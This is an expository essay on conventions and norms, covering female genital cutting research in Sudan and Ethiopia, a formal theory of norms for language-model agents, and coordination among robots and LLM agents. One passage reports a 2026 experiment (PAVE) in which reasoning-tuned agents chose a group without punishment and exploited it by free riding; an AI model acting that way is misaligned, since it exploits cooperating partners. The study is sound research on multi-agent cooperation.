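Efferson, Vogt and colleagues looked for this gap in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, the manuscript of an article published in *Science* in 2015). Parents may not answer questions about cutting honestly, so the researchers used other evidence. Families in Gezira usually have girls cut before they start school at six, often in the summer holiday just before. Families also put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In June and July 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls entering one school in each community, about 2,300 girls. During routine medical examinations, doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cut.

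One community had an estimated rate of 100 per cent. The other 44 had intermediate rates that rose smoothly from the lowest to the highest. Efferson and colleagues compared three statistical models. In the first, all communities had the same rate; in the second, each had one of two rates; and in the third, each had its own. The third model fitted far better, even after a penalty for its greater complexity.

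A community might contain two separate marriage pools, one for families that cut and one for families that do not. Efferson and colleagues therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices. In every community some said yes and others said no. They then built a larger model, in which families could choose whether to insist on a match and could sort themselves into separate pools. It still predicted no stable mixture of cutting and non-cutting families within a community.

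They also measured attitudes, using a computer task that records how readily people associate pictures of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or unpleasant words. If people belonged to two groups with opposite norms, their scores should have formed two clusters, but the scores of the 2,260 adults tested formed one, centred close to neutral. This is weaker evidence than the cutting rates because such tests are noisy, and noise can merge two clusters into one.

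The cutting rates could also be wrong, because a community where everybody eventually cuts would appear mixed if some families wait until after a girl starts school. But late cutting is unlikely to explain such a smooth spread of rates across 44 communities. The study is strong evidence against the simple account that all the families in a village are stuck with the same practice. Efferson told Dewedar, a journalist for SciDev.Net, that the study could not show which interventions work best because the researchers had not tested any.

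### Replies and later evidence

Defenders of the convention account can say that the communities were still changing, since a village going from 100 per cent to zero has to pass through the rates in between. Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, note that nobody has specified how fast a practice should vanish once it passes the threshold, so a conclusive test is not yet possible. This defence protects the theory from refutation but makes it less informative, because if a village can stay halfway for twenty years, the theory gives little help to someone planning a five-year programme.

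People may instead coordinate on something other than marriage. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues argued in 2011 that in Senegal and the Gambia, cutting shows older women that a younger woman respects their authority and deserves a place in their social circle. *The role of older women in contesting norms* describes how researchers have extended Mackie's account to other concerns, including ethnic identity, religion, honour and hygiene. Mackie has dropped the sharp distinction between conventions and norms, and now defines social norms by what people in a group believe to be typical and approved. These broader accounts fit mixed villages more easily, but they no longer give the clear prediction that Efferson and colleagues could test.

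Novak (2017), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, used data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso and argued that households may differ in how many of their neighbours must abandon female genital cutting before they will abandon it too. A community can then remain stable with some families practising it and others not.

Suppose that 30 per cent of a village's families always cut, 30 per cent never do, and the other 40 per cent follow the majority. The cutting rate can then stay at 70 per cent, if the followers cut, or at 30 per cent, if they don't, because either way the followers are already doing what most families do. If the proportions of families that always or never cut also vary between villages, a graph of 45 villages might well show no gap between high and low rates, even though 40 per cent of families are following the majority. The Sudanese data therefore count against a convention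 that everyone follows for the same reason, but not against social influence in general.

Two studies from West Africa also suggest that both individual differences and other people's behaviour matter in female genital cutting. Marc Bellemare, Lindsey Novak and Tara Steinmetz reported in 2015 that individual and household factors accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in women's support for cutting. Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson found in 2017 that girls were more likely to be cut in ethnic groups where cutting was more common. Cut women had more surviving children than uncut women in groups where most women were cut, and fewer in groups where most were uncut. We would expect this if women gain by matching those around them, although other differences between the women could explain it.

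*Analysing Normative Influences on the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* similarly reports that girls in Senegal faced a high risk of being cut where more than 30 per cent of the women in their community had been. But neighbours also tend to share a religion and an ethnic group, so a high local rate may indicate shared beliefs as much as pressure to conform.

Myers and colleagues asked more directly about expectations. They interviewed 5,163 adults in nine neighbouring areas of Ethiopia, where female genital cutting has been illegal since 2005. Only 6.3 per cent said they would want a daughter or daughter-in-law cut. Of these supporters, about 78 per cent thought their neighbours would disapprove if a local family arranged it, and only 3 per cent thought they would approve. Most supporters also believed that few others shared their view. Expecting others to favour cutting,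 or to approve of it, therefore does not seem to have sustained their support.

However, people were more likely to support cutting if those they chatted with, respected or could borrow money from also supported it. Myers and colleagues think influence is the most likely reason, but a single survey cannot rule out that people choose friends who agree with them.

This community may also have already abandoned an older convention. In 2010, about 90 per cent of married women interviewed there had been cut. Mothers reported that 87 per cent of their married daughters aged 35 or over had been cut, compared with 53 per cent of those under 25, and girls no longer need to be cut to marry. The survey provides good evidence about why a minority still favours cutting, but little about why nearly everyone once did it.

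### Different diagnoses, different remedies

A public pledge to stop cutting would work well if cutting were purely a marriage convention, because each family would stop once it knew that enough others had. It would have less effect on families that practise cutting because they believe in it. The economist Sonja Vogt told the University of Zurich that public declarations may simply bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

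In the village where 70 per cent cut, a festival attended by the 30 per cent who always refuse would change nothing. To bring the rate below half, organisers would have to win over more than half of the followers. The rate would then fall to 30 per cent. Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr used more general models in 2020 and found that recruiting a representative sample of families starts a wider change more reliably than recruiting those most willing to stop.

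If neighbours' disapproval keeps the practice going, a programme has to change what people disapprove of, or correct mistaken beliefs about it. The table shows how a family that now cuts its daughters would respond to three changes if it had only one reason for cutting.

| Why the family cuts | Most families now want uncut brides | Neighbours no longer mind uncut girls | Only the future in-laws would know | Suitable remedy |
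|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find a husband for the daughter | Stops | Continues | Continues | A joint pledge |
| To avoid neighbours' disapproval | Continues, if neighbours still disapprove | Stops | Stops | Changing or correcting views of what others approve of |
| Its own beliefs about religion or health | Continues | Continues | Continues | Persuasion on those subjects |

Real families may have all three reasons. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe an experiment with films about a Sudanese family that disagrees about cutting. One version included arguments about health, religion and femininity, another included arguments about marriage prospects, a third included both, and a control version left the subject out. The researchers assigned the films at random to groups of communities, covering 122 communities and 7,729 people, and measured attitudes a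 week later. The film with both kinds of argument had the clearest effect, improving attitudes to uncut girls by about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with the control. This suggests that programmes should address more than one motive. But the effect was small, and the experiment didn't measure whether parents stopped cutting.

Surveys can help identify the motives if they ask separately what people do, what they expect others to do, and what they think others approve of. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* shows why the answers should stay separate. Between two waves of the survey, people in places with more campaign events became less likely, relative to people elsewhere, to say that most of their community or friends practised cutting, or that Sudanese society thought it appropriate. But their own views on whether it was appropriate for families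 in their community showed no clear difference. The researchers combined all four answers into a single "social norms" score, which hides this contrast.

Even separate answers do not show what causes what, since people who favour a practice may assume that others do too. Researchers can learn more by changing one belief and seeing whether behaviour changes. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott did this in a Saudi study published in 2020. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true level of support. About 32 per cent of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about approval had kept some men from signing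 their wives up. But the information may also have led men to expect more wives to work, so a stricter test would tell one group about approval and another about behaviour.

Researchers can separate sanctions from the other causes by observing what people do when nobody can identify them. They cannot arrange for parents to cut their daughters in secret, but they can ask about cutting in a way that hides each person's answer. In one method, half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see those four plus "I would want my daughter cut". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.22, about 22 per cent of people agree with the extra statement.

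In 2016, researchers using indirect questions estimated that 22 per cent of people supported cutting in the Ethiopian community that Myers and colleagues later studied. In 2021 and 2022, 6.3 per cent said openly that they supported it. Part of the difference may be a real decline, but Myers and colleagues report that at least a tenth of respondents there hide their true views when asked directly. If they do so because they fear disapproval, sanctions in this community now work against cutting, or at least against admitting to favouring it.

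## A formal definition for agents built on language models

Researchers can tell a man what his neighbours think about wives who work, but they can't change what he remembers of those neighbours. They can do something like this with an agent built on a language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues), because the agent can keep its memories as text, which its designers can rewrite.

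In December 2024, Leibo and colleagues used this possibility to formalise Millikan's account, in which later acts take their form from earlier ones. Their paper is more than 100 pages long and, according to *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, began a series. In a shorter paper from March 2026, Leibo and colleagues revise the definitions and defend the theory as an account of human behaviour.

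### Playing the part of Alice

Leibo and colleagues model a person, say Alice, as an actor who plays the part of Alice. The actor has a memory, which is a list of short texts, and a prediction network, which works like a language model. When something happens, the actor retrieves the relevant memories and uses the network to predict what a person like Alice would do in that situation. Alice then does what the network predicts.

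In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory records that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely prediction is that she eats the apple. If it also recorded that her friend Bob had asked her to save the apple for him, she would probably eat the banana.

If there were a plate instead of the banana, Alice would not eat it, though she has no memory of being told that plates are inedible. The network learned this in training and stores it in its *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions. Leibo and colleagues suppose that a memory people retrieve often enough also becomes stored in the weights. For example, someone who once had to read that Paris is the capital of France eventually knows it without having to read it.

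### Editing the precedents

To say that an actor would have done something different, we need to know which actions count as different. Leibo and colleagues treat two expressions as similar if swapping one for the other hardly changes what the network predicts next. They require the change to be smaller than some small number ε, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

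Suppose a caller who hears "hello" starts talking with probability 0.9 and otherwise hesitates. The divergence is about 0.002 if "hallo" lowers that probability to 0.88, and about 1.15 if "duck duck duck" lowers it to 0.2. With ε set at 0.01, only "hallo" counts as the same greeting as "hello".

The main operation is the memory edit, *R*<sub>*f*</sub>. It takes a fraction *f* of the memories in which the actor or anyone else did *a* in the relevant situation, and replaces *a* with a different action, *a′*. An actor is *convention sensitive* if editing all these memories makes *a* less likely than before and less likely than *a′*, and if *a′* becomes steadily more likely as *f* rises. The 2026 version drops the requirement that *a′* end up more likely than *a*.

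Finally, an actor *reproduces* *a* at rate *r* if it now does *a* with probability above *r*, and some edit would make it do *a′* with probability above *r*. Leibo and colleagues call the smallest edited fraction that achieves this the counterfactual weight of precedent. Despite the name, a smaller fraction means the actor is easier to sway.

Suppose Ana remembers 20 telephone calls in which the person answering always said "hello". If we changed a fraction *f* of these to "ahoy", her chance of saying "ahoy" would be *f*²/(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²). Ana therefore follows precedent and leans towards the majority.

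| Calls changed to "ahoy" | *f* | Chance that Ana says "ahoy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 13 | 0.65 | 78% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 84% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

Ana now always says "hello", and changing 14 calls would make her say "ahoy" more than 80 per cent of the time. If *r* is 0.8, she therefore reproduces "hello" at that rate, and her counterfactual weight of precedent is 0.7.

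Agreement alone would not pass this test, because the agents might all say "hello" regardless of what they remembered. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises, on related grounds, studies that treat converging behaviour among such agents as evidence of a norm.

One friend who says "ahoy" has almost no effect on Ana, because changing a single call raises her chance of saying it to only 0.3 per cent. Leibo and colleagues conclude that people can replace a convention only by acting together.

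To see how many people it might take, imagine a large population of people like Ana, whose memories always match current usage, and a committed group who always say "ahoy". If the group is 10 per cent of the population, the use of "ahoy" stalls at about 11.5 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, "ahoy" spreads until everyone says it, because each new speaker wins over others. The threshold is 3 − 2√2, or just over 17 per cent. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, which the 2026 paper cites, the threshold was around 25 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from an invented example and depends heavily on how strongly Ana favours the majority, so its rough agreement with the experiment means little.

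### When everyone has to play their part

Many conventions need several people to do different things that fit together. Leibo and colleagues calculate the probability that a group succeeds by multiplying the probabilities that each member does their part. If 50 people on a station platform should stand aside to let passengers off, and each does so with probability 0.99, the chance that all 50 do is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For the whole group to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each person could fail only about once in 475 times. If the pattern had ten steps, and each person did their part at each step with probability 0.99, the group would complete it perfectly less than 1 per cent of the time.

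Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't know how to behave on the London Underground and steps onto the tracks. They add that any action with a similar meaning counts, which makes success more likely. Stepping back from the doors is as good as stepping to one side.

The calculation also assumes that each person's lapses are independent of everyone else's and that a single lapse spoils the pattern. One person on the tracks does stop the trains, but on the platform at least 48 of the 50 people stand aside 98.6 per cent of the time, and two people in the way only slow the others down. The product therefore measures how often everyone conforms, which matters more for some conventions than for others. It does not measure how long a convention lasts, since some, like handing out cigars, continue even when many people ignore them.

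### From disapproval to norms

Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to sanctions with another edit. Suppose Ana remembers Bea answering the telephone with "ahoy", and we add to that memory that Bea's mother winced. If this makes Ana less likely to say "ahoy", she is sensitive to wincing as a sanction, even though nobody has winced at her. Similarly, people who complain to a friend about the prime minister probably won't change the prime minister's behaviour, but they may change the friend's idea of how a prime minister should behave.

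The inequality alone would count some advice as a sanction. If Bea's mother had said that the line was bad and "ahoy" was hard to hear, this might also have put Ana off saying it, but it would have been advice. Leibo and colleagues exclude such advice in the accompanying text, where they say that sanctions convey approval or disapproval.

They also argue that people learn from precedent what counts as disapproval. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public. Her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

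A convention's *scope* is the set of people who reproduce it. One author's family expected everyone to wash their hands on coming home, which is a convention of narrow scope. Disapproval of littering in parks has *generic* scope, because strangers across a whole society share it. A behaviour is *normative* in a situation if at least one convention of generic scope encourages it or discourages the alternative. This definition of "norm" is unusually narrow. Under it, four households that shame one another into paying for a lane would not have a norm, because they all know one another.

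On this definition, norms depend on conventions, because people copy from others what to disapprove of. Suppose a man remembers many occasions when someone dropped a wrapper and bystanders frowned. If we edit his memories so that the bystanders shrugged, he will tend to shrug too, and he will have less reason not to drop his own wrappers. Precedent therefore affects whether he litters, even though his memories of what other people do with wrappers are unchanged.

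Behaviour that people approve of isn't always a convention. Leibo and colleagues give the example of skilful woodworking, which other people encourage but which carpenters also keep up because it makes the things they build stable.

However, people probably do not copy all their disapproval from others. If we edited a woman's memories so that in them nobody had ever minded being punched, she would probably still object when someone punched her. In the experiment on punishing defection, too, people did not simply punish whatever departed from the majority. Leibo and colleagues' definition would leave out any norm whose sanctions came entirely from disapproval that people had not copied. But most norms probably draw on both copied and uncopied disapproval, as when bystanders learn from others how seriously to take a punch.

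### Two conjectures about norms

Leibo and colleagues make two conjectures, which they explain but do not prove. The first is that populations with established norms tend to keep them. Each sanction makes people less likely to break the norm and serves as a precedent for further sanctions.

When a norm works well, people rarely see it enforced. If only one walker in a thousand drops a wrapper, someone who sees 5,000 walkers in a year has about five chances to see anyone frown at littering. In Henrich and Boyd's model, rare violations helped norms last because punishing then took little effort. Here they also leave people with few examples of punishment to copy. Gossip may make up for this, since a hundred people can hear about one dropped wrapper.

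The second conjecture is that newcomers adopt a population's norms because they see sanctions, even those aimed at someone else. It assumes that newcomers recognise sanctions, which Briggs at first did not, and that their prediction networks resemble those of the population.

Results from agents built on language models do not yet support this conjecture well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, found that in 55.3 per cent of tests the best agent completed its task without breaking a hidden, arbitrary norm, and that agents learned mainly from their own violations. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, report that newcomers with only a memory of past interactions mostly failed to follow hidden norms. Agents with an extra component for learning norms did better, but also copied quirks that nobody enforced. These results concern programs in artificial settings,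 and the conjecture may still be true of people. But they suggest that memory and prediction alone are not enough for a newcomer to tell a norm from a habit.

### Does the memory edit exclude skills?

Like Millikan, Leibo and colleagues say that skills are not conventions, but their formal definitions leave out how well a behaviour works. Suppose Ana chooses both kitchen tools and greetings by imitating what she remembers other people doing, and she remembers 20 people cutting bread with a knife. If we change the knife to a fork in 14 of those memories, she will probably use a fork. Editing her memories of greetings would change her greeting in the same way, so we cannot use such edits to distinguish a skill from a convention in someone who simply imitates.

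It may fail even if Ana chooses whatever has worked in the past. The edit changes what somebody did but leaves the other memories alone. If the next memory is that the slices came out clean, Ana now has false evidence that forks cut bread well, and she would switch to a fork for that good reason.

Existing agents imitate in this way when they do skilled work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that answered questions about hospital records by writing code, using similar tasks from its memory as examples. The agent answered 17 per cent of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 examples, 13 per cent when it also stored everything it did, and 39 per cent when it also stored only its correct work. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, including any mistakes.

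Deleting a faulty rule may not eliminate it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent can follow a faulty rule, store a record of what it did, and later derive the same rule from that record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation. These agents search hospital records, which is not a convention, but they would probably search differently if we edited their precedents.

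A better edit would change the results as well as the actions, and keep some of the original memories. Ana would then remember 14 people mangling bread with forks and six cutting it cleanly with knives. If she cares about results, she will keep using a knife. After the same edit to her telephone calls, she would remember 14 callers who responded normally to "ahoy", and would probably say it herself. This edit separates the two cases, but whoever makes it has to know what forks do to bread, so the actor's memory is no longer enough to define the difference. The edit still would not work for the cassava cook, who can't see her results for years.

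The edit is also less reliable for old habits. A woman who has said "hello" for forty years may no longer need any memory of other people saying it. Leibo and colleagues hold that removing a memory has no effect once its content is in the weights, and that some conventions reside there. Editing all her memories might therefore change nothing, and the test would miss the convention because it was well established. To detect it, we would have to retrain the network on a history in which people said "ahoy". The 2026 paper suggests a comparison of this kind with its example of a language model trained only on material from 1950, which would have absorbed different ideas about authority and the sexes from one trained on material from 2025.

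### Can precedent hold anyone back?

The 2024 paper's definitions do not seem to imply its claim that only norms, not conventions, can inhibit what individuals otherwise favour. Suppose Ben likes to answer the telephone with "yes?". If he remembers *h* people saying "hello" and *y* saying "yes?", let the odds that he says "hello" be *h*² to 4*y*², where the 4 represents his liking for "yes?". With ten memories of each, he says "yes?" 80 per cent of the time. With 16 of "hello" and four of "yes?", he says "hello" 80 per cent of the time. Precedent has inhibited what he would otherwise favour, though nobody disapproves of either word.

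A defender of the claim could reply that Ben favours saying "hello" once most people say it. But in that sense of "favours", a walker who expects frowns for dropping the wrapper favours carrying it, so norms could not inhibit anyone either.

Guala and Mittone's button game is also evidence against the claim. A shared history made tempted players much more likely to keep to their group's colour, even though no one could punish them. Loyalty to their partners may explain some of this. It seems safer to say that sanctions can make people keep up a behaviour they know is a burden, while precedent rarely does so for long.

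### Built-in rewards and the argument from simplicity

The main rival to this theory is *rational choice*, in which people choose the action with the highest expected value to them. Lewis's coordination problems and most models of punishment use this approach. The modeller assigns a payoff to each outcome, treats conventions as equilibria, and represents sanctions as changes in payoffs. Leibo and colleagues object that the modeller often has little basis for choosing the payoffs, even though small differences in them can greatly change the results. The threshold for keeping right, for example, depended on the payoff chosen for a collision.

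They do not deny that incentives affect people. They argue that a theory without built-in rewards can explain the same facts more simply. First, a powerful enough prediction network can imitate someone who maximises a payoff. Given a prompt for the most effective action to maximise quarterly profits, the network will produce a profitable one. Second, both theories need something like a language model to represent common sense, but rational choice theory also needs a table of rewards.

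Leibo and colleagues also argue that rational-choice theory has trouble explaining where tastes come from. In their account, a person who grew up happily listening to Mongolian folk music remembers this, infers that they are the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it again. Rational-choice theorists can explain how tastes change by adding a slower process that shapes preferences, but Leibo and colleagues compare such additions to the extra circles that Ptolemy's astronomy needed.

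On their view, calculating consequences is itself something people learn to do where it is appropriate. Economics journals reject papers that break the axioms of expected utility, and managers have to defend decisions with figures. Elsewhere people may be highly skilled without calculating. Most of the Hadza bow-makers in the study by Harris and colleagues justified their designs with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that experts don't always work out the best design for themselves, but weaker evidence that rewards play no part, since a hunter with a bad bow goes hungry and may then copy someone else's.

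The weakness of the argument from simplicity is its first step, that a network can imitate a maximiser. Such a network can imitate almost anybody, so the theory predicts little until someone supplies the memories, the instructions and the training text. Any comparison of simplicity should count these too. A payoff model needs only three payoffs, and it gives a definite threshold that could turn out to be wrong.

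Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, show how much a modeller may have to supply. They tried to reproduce two human experiments with agents built on language models, one on punishing selfish strangers and one on gossip and exclusion. Without individual personalities, every agent punished. Agents trusted punishers more than non-punishers, as people do, only after the researchers also had them consider what kind of person their partner was. To match the human results on exclusion, the researchers had to reintroduce the payoff in words, by adding a question about the best strategy for "maximizing your long-term earnings".

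Leibo and colleagues could answer that a sentence is easier to choose than a set of numbers, and that one network can be used in many studies. Both are advantages for studying how people interpret a situation or acquire a taste, but neither shows that people lack built-in rewards. A language model predicts that hungry Alice will eat partly because hungry people wrote about eating, and whatever made them eat affected what they wrote. If that was something like a reward, the model has learned its effects without containing it.

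Many current language models have also been trained with rewards for good answers, so they are imperfect examples of a mind without rewards. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that did not. Agents built on models tuned for reasoning chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents built on GPT-4o chose the group with punishment and cooperated. The models may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the result to rewards alone. Still, learning from a great deal of human writing was not enough to make them all treat free riding alike.

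## What the distinction changes in the design of cooperative systems

Robots from four makers might share a warehouse. They have to pass each other on the left or the right in narrow aisles, share a few charging points and pick up boxes. When something goes wrong, the manager can announce a rule, fine the makers or have the robots practise. Which of these helps depends on whether the warehouse needs a convention, a norm or a skill.

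### Aisles, chargers and boxes

Two warehouse robots can pass each other without slowing down if both keep right or both keep left. If one keeps right and the other left, they have to stop, and each loses, say, 10 seconds. Either side would do as long as all the robots use the same one, so the warehouse needs a convention. A notice asking all the makers to have their robots keep right should be enough, since a maker whose robots kept left would only delay them.

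Charging is harder to arrange. Batteries charge slowly once they are nearly full, so a robot that stays plugged in from 80 to 100 per cent holds up others that need the power more. Suppose that staying is worth £1 to the robot's maker and costs the waiting robots £3 of lost work, and that each maker owns a quarter of the robots. On average, 75p of the loss falls on the maker's own robots, so the maker still gains 25p, whatever the other makers do. The warehouse therefore needs a norm of leaving at 80 per cent, with an expected penalty of more than 25p for staying. A maker that owned more than a third of the robots would bear more than £1 of the loss, and would have its robots leave at 80 per cent without any penalty.

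Gripping a box is a skill. The right pressure depends on the box and the robot's hand, not on how other robots grip. Robots get better at gripping through practice and tests.

The wrong remedy can seem to work. Suppose robots have lamps for signalling before they back out of a bay, and the manager fines makers whose robots fail to signal. Soon every robot flashes its lamp, but one maker's robots flash twice to mean "I am backing out", and another's flash twice to mean "go ahead, I am waiting". The fines have made the robots signal without giving them a shared code. Fines for blocked aisles have a similar weakness. If half of the robots keep left and half keep right, both halves get blocked equally often, so the fines give no maker a reason to prefer either side. A fine for keeping left would work, but mainly because makers would learn from it which side to use.

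Every maker understands an announcement about charging but still gains 25p by ignoring it. A single rule about grip pressure could damage boxes, because a grip firm enough for a crate of tins would crush a box of eggs.

| | Announcing one rule for all | Fining failures | Practice and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing in aisles | Works | Adds little, unless the fine names a side | Works only if the makers' robots practise together |
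| Sharing chargers | Changes little | Works if the expected fine exceeds the gain | May teach robots to overstay more profitably |
| Gripping boxes | Can do harm | Gives makers a reason to improve, but no method | Works |

The distinction also affects what designers should build into an agent. Mellema and colleagues point out that an agent with a built-in preference for walking on the right will keep doing so after everyone else has moved to the left. They suggest giving it a preference for walking in straight lines without bumping into others, and a slight bias to the right when all else is equal. A robot built like this would keep right in most warehouses but could adapt to one where the others keep left.

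### Rules fixed in advance and conventions that emerge

By the 1990s, computer scientists were comparing these two ways of getting a convention. In 1995 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied "social laws", which a designer fixes before the agents start work. One example was a traffic law for robots on a grid, which prevented collisions while still letting each robot reach its destination. They showed that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. In 1997 they studied conventions that emerge among the agents themselves. Their simulated agents met in pairs and switched to a different action if it had earned them more in recent meetings. Populations of such agents could settle on a shared action without anyone choosing it.

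For the aisles, a fixed rule is clearly better. If there are 1,000 meetings an hour and the robots are evenly split between left and right, about 500 meetings go wrong. Both robots lose 10 seconds each time, so nearly three hours of robot time are lost every hour. A notice would end this at once, whereas an emerging convention would take time to spread.

A population left to itself may also settle on the worse option. *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli 2024), which uses "norm" for both regulations and conventions, notes that differences in quality between the options may matter little unless they are very large. A designer can set a rule instead, but only for problems that somebody has foreseen, and only if all the makers accept the designer's authority. Robots that meet in a public street, for example, may have no manager in common.

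### Partners who have never met

Makers often train robots separately and bring them together later. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A maker can train a robot this way by *self-play*, in which its partners are copies of itself. At first the copies flash their lamps at random. If one happens to flash, the other happens to wait, and they pass smoothly, both become slightly more likely to do the same again. Eventually a flash reliably means "I am going first". In another maker's laboratory, chance may lead to the opposite meaning, so robots that coordinate well with their own copies may misread each other's signals when they meet.

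*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) shows how to make agents less dependent on such codes. In a simple example, two players who cannot communicate must each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine together, but which one depends on chance. Two agents from separate training runs therefore match only about one time in nine and score an average of 0.11 points.

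Other-play randomly swaps the labels of equivalent levers for one of the partners during training. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" may therefore pull a different lever from its partner, so its average payoff falls to 0.11 in training too. Both agents learn to pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one both can identify. They earn a tenth of a point less than they would by agreeing on another lever, but they can also coordinate with partners they haven't trained with.

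Other-play also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Agents trained by a self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Adding other-play raised the score with agents from separate runs to about 15 and barely changed the score with training partners.

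To use other-play, designers must specify which options are equivalent, and the method cannot help where nothing distinguishes one good option from another. In a perfectly symmetrical aisle, it would treat left and right as equivalent and the robots would have to guess, so a notice would still be useful. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a related problem. Several incompatible strategies can all be best by the standard of other-play, and separately trained agents may choose different ones. A tie-breaking rule solves the mathematical problem, but the rule is arbitrary, and the original aim was to coordinate without arbitrary agreements.

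In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues instead trained agents with many different partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. In a simulated kitchen, these agents worked better with people than agents trained by self-play did. This approach suits a warehouse where new makers keep arriving, provided that the practice partners vary in the same ways as the real ones.

### How language-model agents settle on a name

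Agents built on language models can also form conventions after they meet. In the *naming game*, two players each choose a name and gain if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game with populations of 24 agents, each population built on one of four models (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each meeting, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings and was instructed to maximise its own points, but was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

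All four kinds of population settled on a single letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did populations choosing from 26 letters. An agent almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and almost always switched after a mismatch, which is good evidence that earlier meetings shaped later choices.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for such cases: whether behaviour becomes more uniform, whether the pattern disappears when agents can no longer affect what is at stake for one another, and whether repeated runs end differently. The paper concludes that the shared letter is a norm, though only weakly by the third test. It counts the 50 lost points as a way for agents to influence one another. But this loss, like people bumping into each other on a busy pavement, does not depend on anyone's disapproval,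 so the shared letter is better described as a convention.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even in populations whose agents had no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this *collective bias* in a version with two letters, Q and M. Agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of first meetings, which is consistent with chance. By the third meeting the figure was about 56 per cent, because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each match on M then made M more likely in later meetings. A manager who tested the robots one at a time would not have found this bias.

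Ashery and colleagues also introduced committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. One population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Both letters had the same payoff, so these differences came from how the models responded to their memories, whereas the two-fifths threshold for drivers came from payoffs. The experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how secure a convention among robots would be.

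Critics objected that the models may have recognised the naming game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how populations of language models behave in a standard experiment, not to show that conventions arise under any conditions. This is a fair defence of the study, but recognising a game might help agents coordinate faster, and robots in an aisle would have no text describing their situation as a game with points.

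### Larger and mixed populations

Group size also affects which convention wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words for every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate large populations. In small groups, early chance could decide which word won. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until it won every time the group reached agreement. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

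A trial with 20 robots might therefore end on the left in some runs and on the right in others, while a fleet of 10,000 would always end on the left. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the pattern in such a large population fails their third test because it is no longer one of several possible outcomes. But Flint and colleagues found that the losing word could in some cases be stable if everyone already used it. The manager could still put up a notice telling a large fleet to keep right, and in those cases the robots might well keep doing so.

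A warehouse with robots from several makers may also have several models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes naming games that mixed models from seven families. The stronger model's convention took over, because larger models stuck more firmly to whatever was most common in their memories and the others adapted to them. This would be harmless when robots choose a side of the aisle, because either side works. It would matter more if the convention favoured one maker, for example if robots gave way to those carrying that maker's kind of box.

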